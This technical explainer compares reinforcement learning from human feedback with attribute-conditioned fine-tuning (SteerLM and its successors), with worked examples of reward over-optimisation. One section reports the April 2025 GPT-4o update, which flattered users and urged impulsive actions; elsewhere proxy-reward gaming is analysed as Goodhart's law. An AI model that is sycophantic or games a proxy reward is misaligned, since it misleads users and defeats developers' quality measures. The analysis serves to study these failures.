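# Attribute-conditioned language models compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback: controllability and over-optimisation

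## Two ways to use human ratings: reinforcement learning and conditioning

A large language model is first trained to predict text, and a plausible continuation of a question is often not a good answer to it. Developers therefore train the model further on human ratings of its responses, in one of two ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to produce responses people would rate highly. Attribute conditioning trains the model on responses of every quality together with their ratings, so that users can later request the ratings they want, such as a helpfulness of 9 with little verbosity and some humour.

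RLHF and conditioning both build on supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and training raises the probability that the model gives to each word of those responses. Supervised fine-tuning does not use bad responses, although rated bad responses also carry information. RLHF and conditioning use that information in two different ways.

### The reward model and the RLHF objective

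In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is called the reference model, and any change made by preference training counts as a departure from it.

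Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The rankings served to train a reward model, a version of the language model that returns a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. For each pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero between the two scores means even odds that a person would prefer $y_w$; a gap of 2 means about 88%.

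The reward model predicts human judgement imperfectly. It correctly predicted the preferences of labellers whose rankings it had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so some of the error comes from the ratings. The model's output is therefore a proxy score for true quality, which here means the human judgement itself.

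In the last stage the language model samples its own responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, here proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. In its basic form, the algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces, measured in nats. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, a change that adds one nat of divergence improves the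 objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with the whole procedure, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

RLHF is now one of several training methods. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) lists it alongside direct preference optimisation, which fits the model to preference pairs without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning on answers whose correctness a program can check.

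### One prompt, two rated responses

A rater might score two responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 9. Response A explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, and gets a 9. Response B claims that the sky reflects the sea, and gets a 2.

RLHF uses the pair to train a reward model to score answer A above answer B. The language model then generates its own answers, and training makes those that score like A more probable and those that score like B less probable. By the end of training, low-scoring answers are rare, and the user cannot specify what rating an answer should have.

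Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning trains the model to imitate both responses. The model learns to produce A when the input is the question plus "helpfulness: 9", and B when the input is the same question plus "helpfulness: 2". The loss is the usual supervised loss, $-\log \pi(y\mid x,v)$, where $v$ stands for the attribute values. In this basic form, training does not sample from the model or maximise a reward. The preference for good answers enters only when someone using the model adds "helpfulness: 9" to the input.

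### Over-optimisation

Suppose there is also a response C, which is long, confident and wrong, and of a kind that the reward model overrates. The reference model gives A 45% of the time, B 50% and C 5%. The reward model scores them 2, 0 and 3, while their true quality on the 0-to-9 scale is 9, 2 and 1. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$, so we can calculate the effect of a weaker penalty in this invented example.

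| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 50% | 5% | 1.05 | 5.1 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 69% | 10% | 21% | 2.00 | 6.6 | 0.43 |
| β = 0.25 | 14% | under 1% | 86% | 2.86 | 2.1 | 2.28 |

At β = 1 quality improves, because B loses most of its share and A gains more of it than C does. At β = 0.25 the proxy score is higher still, but quality is lower than it was at the start. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how it develops in controlled experiments and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The concern persists beyond early RLHF. A proof in *Theoretical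 Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links the damage from a proxy reward to a larger error in the reward and a weaker KL penalty, and *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) still describes improvement followed by over-optimisation as the normal course of training against a reward model.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a method shifts the model towards high proxy scores. It is usually measured by KL divergence from the reference model, but this measure is fair only within a single method. Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and found that PPO needed far more KL divergence both to improve quality and to degrade it. They advise against using KL to compare amounts of optimisation across methods. This complicates comparisons of RLHF with conditioning,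 which would benefit from a common measure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that reward models trained on subjective judgements can favour sycophancy, where a language model agrees with users whether or not they are right. The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

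OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the causes. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and an additional reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. Memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse in some cases. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in a live test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the positive results.

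This account is weaker evidence than it may look, because OpenAI calls it an early assessment and writes that each change "may have played a part". The post reports no run with the thumbs signal removed, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed compared with memory or the other changes. Over-optimisation in the strict sense means that quality starts to fall as a model is optimised harder against a fixed proxy. The post does not establish this, because OpenAI changed the proxy. The case does illustrate well the mismatch that makes over-optimisation possible, since several measures of approval improved while the behaviour became worse.

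In a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said that a single default could not capture every preference among the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. The company promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities.

### Where conditioning came from

CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters from the software company Salesforce, was already designed for control at the time of use. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, put a control code $c$ in front of the training text, for example to name its source, so that the model learned $p(x\mid c)$ instead of $p(x)$. Some codes were ratings. Given the code for reviews, the model wrote praise of a hair product after "Rating: 5.0" and a complaint about a flimsy case after "Rating: 1.0". These stars rate the product rather than the writing, so a one-star review can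 still be an excellent review.

Conditioning on how well something was done comes from reinforcement learning research in which programs learn to play games or move simulated robots. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, observed that a poor attempt at a task is a perfect demonstration of how to earn a low reward. A program can therefore learn from every recorded attempt if it is trained to choose actions given both the situation and the reward that followed. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, arrived at the same idea at almost the same time. Instead of predicting rewards, as standard methods do, his method takes them as input, in commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time".

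Kumar and colleagues also derived their method from a problem very close to the RLHF objective: maximise expected reward under a limit on the KL divergence from existing behaviour. Write $\tau$ for a course of action, $Z$ for its total reward and $p_\mu$ for the distribution in the data. The solution has the same exponential form as in RLHF, and it splits into two factors:

$$p^*(\tau\mid Z)\propto p_\mu(\tau\mid Z),\qquad p^*(Z)\propto p_\mu(Z)\,\exp(Z/\beta)$$

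At any given level of reward, the best policy therefore matches the behaviour already in the data at that level, which supervised training on labelled attempts can learn. All of the improvement comes from choosing high levels of $Z$ more often. On this analysis, conditioning moves optimisation pressure from training to the choice of which value to request. In practice, Kumar and colleagues reported a significant gap between their results and those of the best reinforcement learning algorithms.

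*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) narrowed that gap using the GPT architecture. Its model takes a sequence of states, actions and the total reward still to be earned, and predicts the next action. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from that total. The model is trained only on a fixed set of recorded attempts. In one demonstration, a model trained on random walks on a graph produced shortest paths when the target was the highest possible total reward. On a set of simulated locomotion tasks, where 100 is expert performance, the method averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning, a leading conventional algorithm, and 46.4 for plain imitation. But where data were plentiful, imitating only the best-scoring part of the recordings did about as well, which leaves some doubt about how much conditioning adds beyond selecting good data.

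*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) grouped these methods as reinforcement learning via supervised learning and showed that a simple two-layer network could match the more elaborate models. It also found that the methods were comparatively weak on data from random behaviour. Textbooks now cover them, including *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Researchers are still developing successors, and *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists variants that condition on demonstrations or future states instead of returns.

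*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from NVIDIA, brought the idea to general-purpose assistants. It conditioned responses on attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity, each written as a whole number from 0 to 9. An attribute prediction model, in effect a reward model with several outputs, supplied the labels. The abstract gives three faults of RLHF as the motive: its training is complicated, it relies on a single score, and users cannot adjust the model's values, for example to create a toxic character for a video game. The abstract does not list over-optimisation among these faults.

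### Two claims

The case for conditioning over RLHF rests on two claims. The first is that conditioning avoids over-optimisation. RLHF shifts the model's samples towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses unlike any that people have rated, where the reward model is least reliable. Conditioning only trains the model to imitate existing responses, given their existing labels. The second claim is that conditioning lets users control the attributes of a response without reducing its quality.

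Responses A, B and C show why the claim about over-optimisation is plausible and why it might fail. Suppose a conditional model has learned perfectly from samples of the reference model. If the labels give both A and C a 9, a request for 9 returns A nine times in ten, because A is nine times as common as C in the data. But if finer labels give C a 9 and A an 8, the same request returns C every time, which is worse than RLHF at β = 0.25.

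Neither claim implies the other. Controllability is how closely the measured attributes of a response follow the values requested. A model that ignored its labels would have no controllability, but it would also run no risk of over-optimisation, because it would amount to an ordinary fine-tuned model. A model can also have perfect controllability and poor true quality, because an attribute prediction model often measures the attributes and makes errors. For example, a user could ask for a 9 and get response C, which scores 9 despite its poor quality. The two properties may even conflict, since the more closely a model follows a request for the top score, the more optimisation pressure that request applies. A model might also follow every setting for humour or length but give worse answers than an RLHF model at each one, and measuring attributes alone would not reveal this.

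## How attribute-conditioned models are trained

Basic attribute-conditioned fine-tuning needs only responses and their ratings. Existing systems also use an attribute prediction model to supply most of the ratings, and some train the language model on responses it has sampled itself. RLHF likewise uses a learned model to rate responses and trains the language model on its own samples. Whether conditioning avoids over-optimisation therefore depends partly on where in training each is used, and NVIDIA's SteerLM and its successors differ in this.

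### SteerLM's four steps

Dong and colleagues started from Open Assistant, a public dataset of about 48,800 crowd-sourced conversations in which each response carries thirteen human ratings between 0 and 1. They kept seven of the ratings and converted them to whole numbers from 0 to 9. Among those they dropped were hate speech and personal information, which they always want at zero and so saw no use in steering. The seven values form a line of text:

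`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

This string describes a very funny response of middling quality.

**Step 1: train the attribute prediction model.** This is a language model that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and writes the attribute string $v$. Its loss is

$$L_1=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,v)}\sum_t \log P_\theta(v_t\mid x,y,v_{<t})$$

where $v_t$ is the $t$-th token of the string, a word or a fragment of one. Each value depends on the ones before it, so the prediction for helpfulness takes the value already written for quality into account.

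**Step 2: relabel the data.** The attribute prediction model generates an attribute string for every response, choosing the most probable token at each position. It can label datasets that have no attribute ratings, such as the 348,600 conversations in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Its labels also replace the human ones in Open Assistant. Dong and colleagues say this reduces noise, because raters misread instructions and vary in strictness, and a model fitted to all their ratings evens out these differences. But the model can only even out errors that differ from rater to rater. If raters as a group overvalue long answers, it learns the same bias and spreads it to every dataset it labels.

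**Step 3: attribute-conditioned fine-tuning.** A fresh copy of the base model now learns to write the response from the prompt and the string:

$$L_3=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,v)\sim D'}\sum_t \log P_\phi(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})$$

Here $D'$ is the relabelled data. The training text is the same as in step 1, except that the string comes before the response instead of after it. The loss counts only the response tokens. In a longer conversation, each response has its own string, so the settings can change from one turn to the next.

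**Step 4: bootstrapping.** Dong and colleagues list every combination of values that occurs in the data with quality at 9. They draw combinations from this list with equal probability, attach them to the training prompts and sample several responses to each, choosing each token from the 50 most probable. The attribute prediction model then labels the samples, and the language model goes through a second round of fine-tuning:

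$$L_4=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y',v'')}\sum_t \log P_\phi(y'_t\mid v'',x,y'_{<t})$$

In this formula, $y'$ is a sampled response and $v''$ is the string predicted for it, which may differ from the string requested. If the request was for quality 9 and the sample scores 6, the model learns from the sample as an example of quality 6. The reinforcement learning methods that SteerLM is based on also treat a failed attempt at one value as a valid example of another.

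When the model is in use, a string of attribute scores precedes each response. For their evaluations, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes, including humour and creativity, to 0. A user who wants jokes only needs to raise the humour score.

Dong and colleagues also estimate that the ratings cost about a tenth as much to collect as those for RLHF, because raters score each response separately, while comparing four to nine responses in pairs takes 6 to 36 judgements. This probably overstates the saving, because InstructGPT's labellers ranked all the responses to a prompt together, and one ranking provides the comparisons for every pair.

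### HelpSteer: new ratings and a shorter procedure

Models trained on Open Assistant sometimes gave inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or wordy answers, and the dataset's ratings for humour and creativity are a poor measure of these faults. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, therefore collected a new dataset of 37,120 rated responses. A 43-billion-parameter language model wrote four responses to each prompt, and about 200 US contractors rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes.

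| Attribute | Rated 0 | Rated 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Fully meets what the user wanted |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong, or does not attempt the task | Complete and free of errors |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | A child could understand it | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | Nothing beyond what the prompt requires | Long, with a lot of extra detail |

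In one example from the rating guidelines, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. A response that merely copies the opening sentence gets 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness, 4 for coherence, and 1 each for complexity and verbosity. High scores for complexity and verbosity are not inherently better or worse than low ones, so it makes sense to let the user set them. NVIDIA's *Llama2 13B SteerLM RM*, the description published with the attribute prediction model, defines verbosity as the amount of detail relative to what the prompt calls for.

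Wang and colleagues also used a different kind of attribute prediction model, a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with a regression head in place of text output. The regression head is an added layer that turns the model's internal representation of the response into one number per attribute. They found that this model worked better than the text-writing version. It predicts nine attributes: the five new ones, plus quality, toxicity, humour and creativity from Open Assistant. It has 13 billion parameters, while the conditional model that learns from its labels has 70 billion. The conditional model trains on Open Assistant alone. They left out bootstrapping because early trials showed that it added little.

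The default settings request 4 for every attribute except toxicity, humour and creativity, which are set to 0. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a tutorial for the company's software, uses the same values, written as one string of nine entries from `quality:4` to `verbosity:4`. The tutorial also leaves out bootstrapping, for simplicity. Without bootstrapping, the attribute prediction model labels a fixed set of responses once and the language model never trains on its own output, so HelpSteer's version is the closest of NVIDIA's methods to plain conditioning. Wang and colleagues report that it took 1,536 GPU-hours, compared with 7,168 for an RLHF model built on the same base.

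### HelpSteer2: cleaner ratings on an absolute scale

A year later, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five attributes and the 0-to-4 scale but had at least three people rate each response, up from one in HelpSteer. Two more people rated a response when the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness. Raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which helps keep the gap between the scores meaningful. The final dataset of 21,362 responses excludes about half of all the annotations.

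Agreement between raters was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness, but only 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity and coherence, on a version of Cohen's kappa where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Users might most plausibly want to adjust complexity and verbosity, and the low agreement on these attributes limits how precisely a model can learn to distinguish their levels.

The new attribute prediction model outputs five numbers and is trained to minimise the squared error between its predictions and the human ratings. Conditioning needs absolute scores like these. The pairwise loss of an RLHF reward model depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding any function $f(x)$ of the prompt to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A response scored 4 on one prompt may then be worse than a response scored 2 on another, and a request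 for "4" would have no fixed meaning. Attribute scores, however, can easily be turned into a reward for RLHF. To train models with PPO, Wang and colleagues combined three of the outputs into a single reward, 0.65 times helpfulness plus 0.8 times correctness plus 0.45 times coherence, and then standardised it.

### The target of SteerLM 2.0

*HelpSteer2* also introduced SteerLM 2.0, which addresses a weakness of the original method. Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning raises the probability of a recorded response given its label, but it never generates a response and checks whether it matches the requested attributes. The loss therefore doesn't penalise a model for rambling when the string contains `verbosity:0`.

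SteerLM 2.0 first defines what a perfectly obedient model would do. Write $a$ for the requested attribute values. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y\mid a,x)=\frac{P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}P(a\mid x,y')\,P(y'\mid x)}\;\propto\;P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)$$

The attribute prediction model gives $P(a\mid x,y)$, the probability that response $y$ has the values $a$. A separate language model, fine-tuned without attribute strings, gives $P(y\mid x)$, which measures how natural the response is for the prompt. A response is probable under the target only if it is both natural and likely to have the requested values. The target resembles the solution of the RLHF objective, which also multiplies the reference model by a factor that depends on the score.

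In principle, step 3 of the original SteerLM already targets this distribution. Suppose that the dataset's responses follow $P(y\mid x)$ and that the attribute prediction model samples each label from its predicted probabilities. Then the responses labelled $a$ follow $P(y\mid a,x)$, and supervised training on unlimited data would reproduce the target. But real data are limited, and a prompt typically has only one response and one label, so the model has to generalise from other prompts to responses with different labels. The fine-tuning data for SteerLM 2.0, about 100,000 conversations written mostly by strong language models, were also mostly good, so they include few low-scoring examples. SteerLM 2.0 is therefore best understood as a way to get closer to the same target.

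### From a score to a probability

The target requires a probability for each possible value of an attribute. The first attribute prediction model was a language model, so it gave a probability for every digit it could write. The regression head returns only a single number, such as 3.5, which SteerLM 2.0 has to convert into probabilities.

It does so with the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Divide the score by 4 to get $r$, and set

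$$\alpha=24r,\qquad \beta=24-\alpha$$

The mean of the curve is then $r$, and the sum of 24 fixes how narrow it is. Wang and colleagues chose 24 because it matches the distribution of the human ratings. The interval is cut into five bins, one for each whole rating from 0 to 4, and the probability of a rating is the area under the curve in its bin:

$$P(a=n)=F_{\alpha,\beta}(X_{n+1})-F_{\alpha,\beta}(X_n)$$

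Here $F$ is the cumulative distribution function and $X_n$ and $X_{n+1}$ are the edges of the bin for rating $n$.

If the edges lie halfway between whole ratings, a score of 3 gives $\alpha=18$ and $\beta=6$. The rating is then 3 with 86% probability, 4 with 6% probability, and otherwise lower than 3. A score of 3.5 gives a 56% chance of a 4, and a score of 3.67 gives 80%. Small differences near the top of the scale and small errors by the attribute prediction model therefore have a large effect on a request for a 4.

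### Importance weights and the baseline

Let $Q_\theta(y\mid a,x)$ be the model in training, which starts as a copy of an original SteerLM model $Q'$. Training minimises its divergence from the target:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{a,x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y\mid a,x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(y\mid a,x)\big)$$

The target does not depend on $\theta$, so this is equivalent to minimising $-\log Q_\theta(y\mid a,x)$ on responses drawn from the target, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on ideal data.

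Nobody can sample from the target directly, because the sum in its denominator runs over every possible response. SteerLM 2.0 instead samples $n$ responses from $Q'$ and gives each one an importance weight:

$$w_i=\frac{P(a\mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i\mid x)}{Q'(y_i\mid a,x)},\qquad w'_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing by $Q'$ corrects for responses that $Q'$ produces too often or too rarely. The unknown denominator of the target is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the weights are normalised to sum to 1.

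These weights have a defect, which Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIn*, identified in an earlier method that SteerLM 2.0 builds on. No weight can be negative, so training pushes up the probability of every sample, including the poor ones, and merely pushes some harder than others. Their remedy uses the fact that a model's probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q_\theta}\nabla_\theta\log Q_\theta(y\mid a,x)=\sum_y\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(y\mid a,x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

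Subtracting an estimate of this quantity leaves the intended direction of training unchanged but makes it much less noisy. The estimate reuses the same samples, with weights that show how far the model has moved since it produced them:

$$b_i=\frac{Q_\theta(y_i\mid a,x)}{Q'(y_i\mid a,x)},\qquad b'_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}$$

The gradient of the loss then becomes

$$\nabla_\theta L\approx-\sum_{i}(w'_i-b'_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log Q_\theta(y_i\mid a,x)$$

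Training makes a response more probable if its share under the target, $w'_i$, exceeds its share under the current model, $b'_i$, and less probable if it falls short. Normalising the weights usually biases an estimate like this. Pandey and colleagues proved that here the estimate is the exact gradient of the average KL divergence between the two sets of weights, and that this average is zero only when the model equals the target.

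They trained models with and without the baseline to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations, and counted how often a model's response beat a reference response. With the baseline, the win rates were 95.2% for summaries and 95.4% for conversations; without it, they were 61.1% and 58.3%. The reward model used in training also judged the responses, so these figures show that the baseline makes optimisation more effective, but not that it makes responses better. When an independent language model judged the conversations, the full method won 74.4% of the time.

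The same experiments give a stronger reason not to rely on the training reward model as a judge. Pandey and colleagues compared two versions of direct preference optimisation, one trained on human preferences and one on preferences supplied by the reward model. Judged by the reward model, the second version did far better on the conversations, at 87.4% against 54.6%. The independent judge rated them about equal, at 66.7% and 67.0%.

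### Three sampled responses

Take the question "Why is the sky blue?" again, with a request for helpfulness 4 and no other attribute. Suppose that the SteerLM model produces three responses:

- A, the good explanation that air scatters blue light more strongly than red.
- C, the long, confident and wrong answer that the attribute prediction model overrates.
- D, a new response, which states only that air scatters sunlight. It is true but incomplete.

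The attribute prediction model scores them 3.5, 3.67 and 3, and the Beta step turns these scores into probabilities of 0.56, 0.80 and 0.06 for a rating of 4. The other probabilities in the table are invented, and they do not sum to 1 because the models could also give other responses.

| | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(a\mid x,y)$, from the attribute prediction model | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| $P(y\mid x)$, from the model without attributes | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
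| $Q'(y\mid a,x)$, from the original SteerLM model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Importance weight $w$ | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Normalised weight $w'$ | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Baseline $b'$ at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $w'-b'$ at the start | +0.13 | +0.11 | −0.24 |

The importance weight for A is 0.56 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.42. At the start $Q_\theta$ and $Q'$ are identical, so the baseline is the same for all three samples. The baseline lowers D's weight from +0.09 to −0.24, so training makes D less probable instead of slightly more probable.

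Each sample of C gets almost the same weight as a sample of A, but $Q'$ produces A four times as often. In a batch of eight samples, with four of A, three of D and one of C, A gets 72% of the total weight, D gets 10% and C gets 17%. These are their relative shares under the target. Under the model without attributes, their relative shares were 40%, 53% and 7%.

If training has now moved the model's probabilities to 0.45 for A, 0.15 for C and 0.15 for D, the baseline weights of the same three samples become 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, and the differences become +0.11 for A, −0.04 for C and −0.07 for D. C still has the highest score, but training now lowers its probability because the model produces it too often relative to the target.

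In practice, training uses the logarithms of these quantities. NVIDIA's *SteerLM 2.0*, a guide to the training software, specifies storing the logarithms of the values in the first three rows of the table for each sampled response. The attribute prediction model therefore runs before the gradient steps begin, and only $Q_\theta$ has to be recalculated during them.

The probability of a real response is a product over hundreds of tokens, so the ratio of $P(y\mid x)$ to $Q'(y\mid a,x)$ can be extreme, and one sample can receive nearly all the weight. In their experiments, Pandey and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over tokens, which keeps the ratios moderate but departs from the formula.

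For *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, settings that favour probable tokens. A smaller doubt is whether the stored log-probabilities account for those settings. If they don't, the weights do not correct for the difference.

### Where scoring and sampling enter

The versions of SteerLM can be compared with RLHF by what the learned scorer does and where the language model's training responses come from.

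| Method and stage | Role of the learned scorer | Responses used for training |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM, steps 2 and 3 | Labels existing responses once | From the datasets |
| SteerLM, step 4 | Labels new samples | The model's own, requested at quality 9 |
| HelpSteer | Labels existing responses once | From the dataset |
| SteerLM 2.0, initial model | Labels existing responses once | From the dataset |
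| SteerLM 2.0, each of two iterations | Sets the weight of every sample | The model's own, ten per prompt |
| RLHF with PPO | Supplies the reward for every sample | The model's own, throughout |

Researchers also use scorers, less visibly, to choose which saved version of a model to keep. Dong and colleagues kept the one with the highest "validation quality" on held-out data but did not specify how they measured it. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues used a benchmark on which GPT-4 grades the answers. Choosing a version this way applies some optimisation pressure even when training itself does not, though the pressure is weak when there are only a few dozen versions to choose from.

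In plain conditioning, the attribute prediction model's errors mislabel existing responses. Training does not search for more responses with the same flaws, so the damage depends on how common such responses were in the data.

Bootstrapping adds a limited search. If the model from step 3 followed its attribute strings perfectly, the new labels would match the requests and the second round would teach it almost nothing. In practice, some samples miss the requested values. Those that the attribute prediction model scores at 9 become new examples of a 9, and the others become examples of lower values. The model therefore learns how to answer later requests for a 9 from its own filtered output, much as in best-of-N sampling. C passes the filter. Dong and colleagues applied bootstrapping only once, and further rounds could let the scorer's errors accumulate.

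SteerLM 2.0 uses the scorer more heavily, since every weight depends on it. In the example, C's share rises from 7% to 17% only because of a scoring error; with an accurate score of 1, its weight would be practically zero. More iterations bring the model closer to the target without moving the target towards higher scores. The second iteration samples from the improved model, but the weights divide by that model's probabilities, so the target stays the same as long as $P(y\mid x)$ and the attribute prediction model do not change.

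Pandey and colleagues compared their full method, which regularly replaces its samples with new ones from the model in training, with a version that always samples from the original fine-tuned model. On the conversation task, fresh samples raised the win rate from 93.3% to 95.4% according to the training reward model, and from 73.9% to 74.4% according to the independent judge. The second difference is well within the margin of error. The gain from fresh samples therefore appeared mainly in the proxy score, but this does not demonstrate over-optimisation, because quality did not fall and the comparison covers only one task and one reward model.

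SteerLM 2.0 also resembles RLHF in that, in practice, its extra training targets a single combination of attribute values, although in theory it should cover many. Wang and colleagues used 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity, because they found that the old setting of 4 for the last two gave worse responses with the new ratings. The model still accepts other combinations, but the extra training corrects its behaviour only for this one. A user who requests short, simple answers therefore relies on what the model learned in the initial round of conditioning, and on how much of that survives the two iterations of extra training.

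## Theory: what conditioning on a high score does to true quality

SteerLM 2.0 and RLHF each aim for a reweighted version of an ordinary language model. If training worked perfectly, comparing the methods would only require comparing the formulas for these two reweighted models. Real training falls short of both, but the formulas show what each method aims for and what it could guarantee about true quality.

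### The two optimal distributions

With the reference model as $P(y\mid x)$, the target of SteerLM 2.0 is the exact conditional

$$P(y\mid a,x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,y)}{P(a\mid x)}$$

The denominator $P(a\mid x)$ is the share of the reference model's responses to this prompt that have the values $a$. The optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

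where $Z_\beta(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The two agree whenever

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log P(a\mid x,y)+c(x)$$

for some function $c$ of the prompt alone. RLHF therefore has the same optimum as a request for $a$ if its reward is the log-probability of $a$ and $\beta=1$.

Conversely, for any reward with a maximum $r_{\max}$, conditioning can produce the RLHF optimum. If a filter accepts each response with probability $\exp\big((r-r_{\max})/\beta\big)$, conditioning on acceptance gives exactly that optimum. Lowering $\beta$ works like conditioning on a rarer event, because the filter accepts fewer responses. Suppose the earlier responses A (good), B (bad) and C (bad but overrated) have rewards of 2, 0 and 3. At $\beta=1$ the filter accepts every C, 37% of the As and 5% of the Bs, which is 24% of all responses. At $\beta=0.25$ it accepts every C, 1.8% of the As and almost no Bs, which is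 5.8% of all responses.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gave the standard interpretation of this similarity. The reference model is a prior, the exponentiated reward is evidence, and the RLHF optimum is the posterior. For a yes-or-no requirement, such as never swearing, the posterior is the reference model conditioned on meeting the requirement. It gives zero probability to responses that break the requirement and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. Without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the single response with the highest reward, even if the reward is a perfect measure of quality.

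Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target from approximating it, and RLHF and conditioning differ in both. Supervised training minimises the KL divergence from the target to the model, which heavily penalises the model for missing responses that the target gives. RLHF minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises the model for producing responses that the target rarely gives. A network that cannot match its target exactly tends to produce too wide a range of responses under supervised training and too narrow a range under RLHF.

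The Bayesian reading is less certain to apply to real training. Developers often limit KL divergence by stopping early instead of adding an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the objection that the formal result probably does not hold for such implicit limits, and that convergence results only suggest what happens in practice in any case.

### A cap on every response

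A probability cannot exceed 1, so $P(a\mid x,y)\le 1$. It follows that no response can gain more than a fixed factor under the exact conditional:

$$\frac{P(y\mid a,x)}{P(y\mid x)}=\frac{P(a\mid x,y)}{P(a\mid x)}\le\frac{1}{P(a\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio on the left, so

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid a,x)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x)\big)\le\log\frac{1}{P(a\mid x)}$$

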